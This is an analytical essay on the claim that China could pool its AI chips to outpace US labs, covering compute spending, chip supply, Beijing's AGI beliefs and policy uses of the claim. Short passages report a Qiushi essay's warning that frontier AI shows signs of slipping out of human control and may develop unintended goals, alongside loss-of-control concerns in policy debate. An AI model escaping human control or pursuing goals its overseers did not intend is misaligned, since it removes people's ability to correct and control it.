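Bank of America made the 2025 estimate for China, and the 2024 figure is calculated from the growth it expected. The bank expected more than half of the 2025 money to come from the government. Goldman Sachs made the 2026 forecast, which excludes state spending. The American figure for 2026 comes from SemiAnalysis and covers only four buyers. In March 2026, Patel estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that all investment in American data centres that year would be nearly a trillion dollars.

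Chinese state programmes sound larger than they are because their totals cover several years. Patel compared a trillion-renminbi subsidy with a year's spending by Microsoft, Meta and Google, but the subsidy seems to have been a Bank of China pledge of financing over five years. That comes to less than $30 billion a year, much of it credit. In June 2026, news reports described a five-year plan to spend nearly $300 billion on data centres. That would be about $60 billion a year, a tenth of what the four American companies were expected to spend in 2026.

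China spends more generously on chip factories. Patel said in August that China subsidises its semiconductor industry significantly more than all other countries combined subsidise theirs. Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, and a state fund put $2 billion into CXMT. This money may eventually matter more than data-centre spending because China lacks chipmaking capacity, but a new factory won't increase this year's chip supply.

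### What a dollar buys

China pays less for buildings, electricity and staff, but its chips do less work per watt. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre and running it for three years. The last two rows allow for the time chips spend waiting for memory.

| | US, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei 910C | China, Nvidia H200 |
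|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity and staff | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable speed | 248 exaflops | 128 exaflops | 227 exaflops |
| Exaflops per billion dollars | 24 | 18 | 14 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on Huawei's chips in China buys about three-quarters as much computing as a dollar spent in the United States. ChinaTalk concludes that H200s would bring China to a similar level of computing per dollar, but by its own totals they would provide less per dollar than Huawei's chips, because they would nearly double the computing China could fit into the same site while more than doubling the cost.

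The American hardware price looks low. ChinaTalk's total works out at $26 billion a gigawatt, while Patel says people put the equipment alone at $40–50 billion, though for newer and faster chips. If the American hardware cost twice as much, the Huawei site would come out ahead. In Epoch AI's comparison of newer chips, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, assuming the latter costs $20,000, but the two move about the same amount of data per dollar.

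China can probably get fair value for its money until it runs out of chips to buy. ChinaTalk's Huawei site would use 200,000 Ascends, a quarter of those Huawei made in 2025. At $20,000 each, Huawei's entire 2026 output would cost $30 billion, which Chinese companies and the state could easily afford. Spending the whole $300 billion plan on sites like ChinaTalk's would require about 9 million Ascends, or six years' production at the 2026 rate. Huawei's growth might make that possible within the plan's five years, but China couldn't double the number of chips by doubling the budget.

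Tencent has already run into this limit. According to ChinaTalk, it cut capital spending by 25% in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. Extra money could go toward outbidding other Chinese buyers, paying smugglers more or building factories. Only building factories would add much to the country's chip supply, and that takes years. By Patel's account, ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production.

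### How Patel's forecasts changed

By March 2026 Patel thought the outcome depended on how soon AI became highly capable. American companies were building far more computing capacity, and if it paid off quickly, the revenue would let them build still more. Anthropic was earning $20 billion a year on equipment that had cost about $50 billion, he said, and China had nothing comparable. But if returns were disappointing and AI took longer to reach certain capabilities than most of the podcast's guests believed, China would have time to build its own supply chain. In that case, he said, "at some point China is able to scale past us".

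The host summed this up as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." People sometimes attribute the line to Patel, who agreed only with a qualification. He said he didn't know what "fast timelines" meant, and that the United States could win without AGI arriving soon. He had just described rapid growth in AI revenue, which could happen well before AGI.

Patel was also careful about how fast China's supply chain would develop. He was sure China could make the older kind of lithography machine without foreign parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, while ASML was already making hundreds. He expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. He declined to forecast as far as 2035 because the margin of error was too large.

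In August he gave firmer numbers. He said the United States was adding 45–50% of the world's new computing capacity in 2022 and China 30–35%. By 2026 the United States was adding 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, and China less than 10%, or under 3 of the roughly 30 gigawatts coming online worldwide. He expected China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, when the world would have more than 200.

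He expected China's growth to speed up that year because new factories would let it add 5–10 gigawatts of domestic chips. His estimate is higher than Epoch AI's forecast. At the efficiency of Huawei's current sites, 5–10 gigawatts would provide as much computing power as 2.5–5 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 1 million in 2028 with Chinese HBM. Other Chinese chipmakers would add to Huawei's total, but probably not enough to close the gap.

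The host asked whether China could add another 50 gigawatts in 2029, and Patel called that "completely reasonable", with some of the chips coming from abroad. He said that if most of the chips were Chinese, the 50 gigawatts would be worth about 20 gigawatts of American chips. Adding 50 gigawatts is hard to reconcile with his forecast of 90–100 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide that year, because China's share would have to jump from under a tenth to about half. He probably meant that it was possible, not that he expected it.

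These numbers weaken his 2024 suggestion that China might have more computing for a single model by 2028–29. If the same discount applied to all 30 gigawatts in 2028, a fully pooled China would have the equivalent of 12 American gigawatts. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40–50% of the 50 gigawatts coming online in 2027. If they split that evenly, each would have about 16 gigawatts by the end of that year, including what it already had. China would do better if many of its chips were foreign, but the host concluded that the leading American lab in 2028 might have more computing than all of China in 2029 or even 2030.

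Patel accepted this only if nothing slowed the American labs, and he thought politicians were starting to slow them. He mentioned a data-centre ban in New York and moratoriums in Texas, along with OpenAI's decisions to hold back a model and pause training for two weeks. He also did not attribute China's lag to export controls alone. American investors take bigger risks on start-ups, he said, whereas China is slower to pick an industry to fund but then subsidises it far more heavily. China would therefore still catch up in chips if advanced AI took long enough to arrive, and he expected its government only to speed AI up.

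## Whether Beijing would do it, and how the claim is used

Patel's argument depends on China's leaders becoming "AGI-pilled". People who ask whether China is "AGI-pilled" often merge three questions: whether its leaders expect AGI, whether they fear it, and whether they are mobilising the country to build it. Only mobilisation would bring the chips together, but belief matters to the argument because Patel expected it to lead to mobilisation.

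It also matters whose beliefs are meant. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises people to settle what they mean by "AGI" and who they mean by "China" before asking how AGI-pilled the country is. Her example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles".

### What the leaders seem to believe

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the evidence as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cited a 2017 government plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a Politburo meeting in spring 2023 that stressed the development of AGI. The Skeptic answered that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the party's newspaper explained it that way a couple of months later. When the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and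 humanoid robots, and the projects aimed for data centres of just 1,024 GPUs.

DeepSeek's sudden success gave the Believer a better argument. Within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. But in its work report that spring, the government talked about applying large models widely and putting AI in phones and computers. The Skeptic also noted that Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot to the public. That is weaker evidence, because a government could hurry to build AI while controlling who may use it.

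ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. The Believer argued that China would build large clusters if it had enough chips. The Skeptic replied, as Patel does, that China had the chips but had scattered them, and blamed this on a lack of belief in AGI. Outsiders can't easily tell which of them was right, because either a shortage of chips or indifference to AGI would lead a country to build small clusters.

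Official statements in 2026 still mostly fit the Skeptic's reading. In the five-year plan released in March, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's state planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In April, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). In March, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributed Chinese developers' different priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to the constraints on their industry.

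China's leaders do care about AI. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) counted 52 mentions of it in the new plan, about five times as many as five years earlier, and noted that computing power has its own chapter. The government wants AI used across 90% of the economy by 2030. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about", but that Xi sees it as a way to improve many other industries.

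Thompson found experts less sure than they used to be that China isn't AGI-pilled, but most of the new evidence concerns companies. Leaked comments from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang is committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, said that Chinese labs were taking AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people think. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year, but who keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same models without him.

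These people could persuade their employers to buy more chips, but they can't make Tencent or Alibaba hand over theirs. Many Chinese scientists also have a different kind of AGI in mind. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that scaling up language models will produce AGI. He and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A leader who took their advice could be "AGI-pilled" without being "scale-pilled", and spend the money on robots.

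### Gwern's case that China follows

A month after Patel's interview, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *The State of Chinese AI*, also described a country with plenty of chips in the wrong places. He guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of H100s, "a dozen here, a thousand there". Patel thought an order from the top could fix this, but Gwern saw deeper causes. He said that founders could lose their savings or their homes if a start-up failed, that Chinese labs preferred to copy results American labs had already shown to be possible, and that nobody wanted to suggest Xi had got AI wrong. On this view, China would keep matching American achievements after the American labs had moved on, and lifting export controls wouldn't change much.

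Gwern called this an "extreme bear case" and said he didn't necessarily believe all of it too strongly. He suggested checking after 12 months whether the best AI data centre was in China, and after 18 months whether people were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better. Neither turned out to be true. In September 2026, VandeHei still put the best Chinese models about half a year behind, the gap Gwern expected to persist. Gwern also suggested checking after six months where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. This test gave his case less support, because in early 2025 that result was arguably DeepSeek's R1, though R1 itself followed an OpenAI model.

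The record supports Gwern's description of Chinese companies better than it supports his explanation, since chip shortages could have produced much the same gap. His argument also doesn't rule out Patel's scenario, because a state programme wouldn't need investors willing to take risks. It would need somebody to tell Xi that the current approach was wrong, which Gwern thought unlikely.

### Fear of losing control

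In September 2026, Western reporters described a Chinese government that didn't much fear rogue AI. VandeHei wrote that Beijing worried mainly about AI turning against the regime, and quoted the intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, on "cognitive warfare against China". According to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. When American AI executives called for a slowdown that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But The Straits Times also reported that month, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers the Americans described.

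On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a much blunter warning, an essay signed 青原 (Qing Yuan) and titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

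The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about deepfakes, cyberattacks, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. Qing Yuan wants AI kept under human control, but also wants room for industry to experiment, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown or for a national project to build AGI. The wording was probably deliberate, because Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

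It isn't obvious what a frightened Chinese government would do. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the blogger Smith (2026) wants to make China "properly scared" of AI, in the hope that it will become more careful. Patel expected Beijing to speed up if it believed in AGI. Fear of losing control of AI might also lead the party to gather the chips under its own supervision. That would create the pool Patel described without the ambition he had in mind, though no such plan is public.

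### Signs of mobilisation by late 2026

China is building computing capacity on a national scale. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a plan to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres using mostly Chinese chips. The state-owned phone company China Mobile is setting up gigawatt-scale data-centre parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). In July, officials and engineers in Shanghai announced an effort to join the country's computing resources into a single grid, which is expected to take decades.

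The grid has nearly the opposite purpose from Patel's pool. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) compares using it to flipping a light switch, so the aim is to give many users easy access to computing. Pooling chips for one giant model would take computing away from most of them. A grid could still help the state pool chips later, since its operators would know where the chips were and might be able to decide who used them.

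As of 2026 the government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, according to Transformer. It has not publicly chosen one lab to lead a national effort or ordered companies to give up their chips. It organised a similar mobilisation for the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Xi invokes such mobilisation in general terms, but ChinaTalk found in 2025 that he had not applied it to AGI. ChinaTalk suggested watching for radical centralisation of resources combined with a change in public tone. The Qiushi essay might count as a change in tone, but the centralisation hasn't followed.

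### Similar arguments by other people

Warnings of a Chinese AGI programme are older than Patel's argument. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

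*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is closer than Patel's interview to the popular claim that China could "outspend" America. It came out four months before the interview. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and then make an enormous effort to compete. He thought that power and construction would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and that China was better at building. His argument was about how much China could build, while Patel's was mainly about who controlled the chips China already had. People may have blended the two, though that is a guess.

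Forum users have made the pooling argument without mentioning Patel. One wrote that even with a tenth of America's compute, China could pool its chips for one big run once the method leaked, because the leading American lab would be using only a small share of US compute. Another calculated in 2025 that about 1.1 million Huawei chips, combined in one system drawing 2.5 gigawatts, would come close to matching the chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026.

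The best-known version is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, China's leader commits to AI in mid-2026 after years of hesitation and begins to nationalise the research. Soon a group led by one company controls almost half of the country's AI compute, and most new chips go to a single secure site beside a nuclear power station. This is very close to what Patel described, but it doesn't show that the scenario drew on him, since the idea was already in circulation. Even after pooling its compute, China remains behind the US and steals an American model. The scenario's date for China's commitment to AI has now passed with no public sign that it has happened.

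### Chip controls

Patel's claim can support very different policies, including tighter export controls. Leaders can change their minds quickly, but chip factories take years to build, so a government worried that Beijing might suddenly commit to AGI would want to limit China's chip supply beforehand.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander cites figures that show how much depends on this. They are projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Patel compared all of China with one American lab, so the last column below makes the simplifying assumption that five labs split the American total equally.

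| Export policy | New US compute, as a multiple of China's | Each of five US labs |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 | 6.2 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 | 2 |
| US also allows sales of advanced chips | About 2 | 0.4 |

In the first two cases, each American lab would add more compute than all of China. In the third, China would pool its compute and add two and a half times as much as any one American lab. The second case is closest to Patel's August 2026 estimates, in which the United States was adding at least seven times as much capacity as China, measured in watts.

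Some people object that a large American lead would frighten China into making its own chips faster. Alexander calls this "too 4D chess". He points out that it is inconsistent to want a small lead for that reason and also oppose safety rules because they might shrink the lead. That doesn't show that China wouldn't react. So far China has responded to the controls by putting more money into chip factories, but it hasn't pooled the chips it has.

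The Trump administration's objection is more basic. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan rejects the idea that AGI is imminent, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. If no sudden leap is coming, the US has less reason to worry about China becoming "AGI-pilled" and more reason to worry about losing chip sales.

### A faster American build-out

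People can also use the same conditional claim to argue for building more American data centres, which Aschenbrenner urged when he called for a trillion-dollar programme. OpenAI used China similarly in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, mentioning it more than 30 times and tying it to data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules.

Transformer argues that this talk of a race has served Silicon Valley's interests. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

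People can profit from a true claim, and Transformer accepts that some of the people involved are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder financed research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls. Its better argument is that China's policies don't show a race to AGI. That counts heavily against anyone who presents the race as a fact, but much less against Patel, who said that China's leaders were not yet convinced. Still, his argument gives the build-out only limited support. More national compute doesn't help with the biggest training run if more companies are sharing it, and the leading American labs have since grown so much that China couldn't catch them just by pooling its compute.

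### Room for safety rules

Alexander uses America's lead in compute to argue for safety rules. The laws he considers, such as California's SB 53, mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that these rules and the stricter ones their supporters might seek next would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

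His figures compare countries, which makes the American lead look bigger than it would if each American lab were compared with a China that had pooled its chips. But even if each lab had only twice China's compute, losing 2% of that to the rules would reduce the ratio to 1.96, so his case for these particular rules still holds. It gives less support to a pause by American labs alone. Alexander reckons that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If the gap between models is half a year, as VandeHei reported, a three-month pause would use up half of it.

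He also thinks China accepts being a year or two behind because its leaders don't believe in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They plan to follow the front-runners and win by putting AI to use faster. If they came to believe in it, as Patel imagined, they would probably stop accepting the gap.

### Avoiding an American national project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Critics can use Patel's claim to argue against such a programme, because if China's leaders aren't yet convinced about AGI, a huge American effort might convince them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. There is a little evidence that American talk of a race affects debate in China. At a meeting in Shanghai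 in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's new AI plan, which opens with a declaration that the US is in a race for dominance, made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

One answer is that Beijing may not need American provocation. Chinese leaders can see what the models do, and Sheehan thinks they judge new evidence without assuming that it points to AGI. Supporters of an American national project, not just opponents, can also use Patel's argument, because it relies on American compute staying divided. A national project would end that division, and with it China's best chance of doing the largest training run.

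*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, sides with the critics. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, a race to build it would risk both war between the great powers and loss of control of the AI, and that the United States would do better to cooperate with China. To support this, they argue that a project of that size would be very hard to keep secret.

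A reader disputed that point in an online comment, citing Patel's suggestion that a scale-pilled Xi could centralise the compute and hide it in a factory that already used a lot of power, such as a steelworks. The reader added that DeepSeek had shown that a leading model needed perhaps only a few hundred brilliant people and a few thousand GPUs, and compared this to the size of the Manhattan Project.

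The two halves of the comment don't fit together well. If a few thousand GPUs are enough, China doesn't need to pool its chips, and Patel's argument is irrelevant. If the project needs hundreds of thousands, a steelworks might hide the electricity use, but the government would still have to take the chips from companies whose engineers and customers would notice. The Manhattan Project itself employed more than 100,000 people, and Soviet spies had infiltrated it well before the first test.
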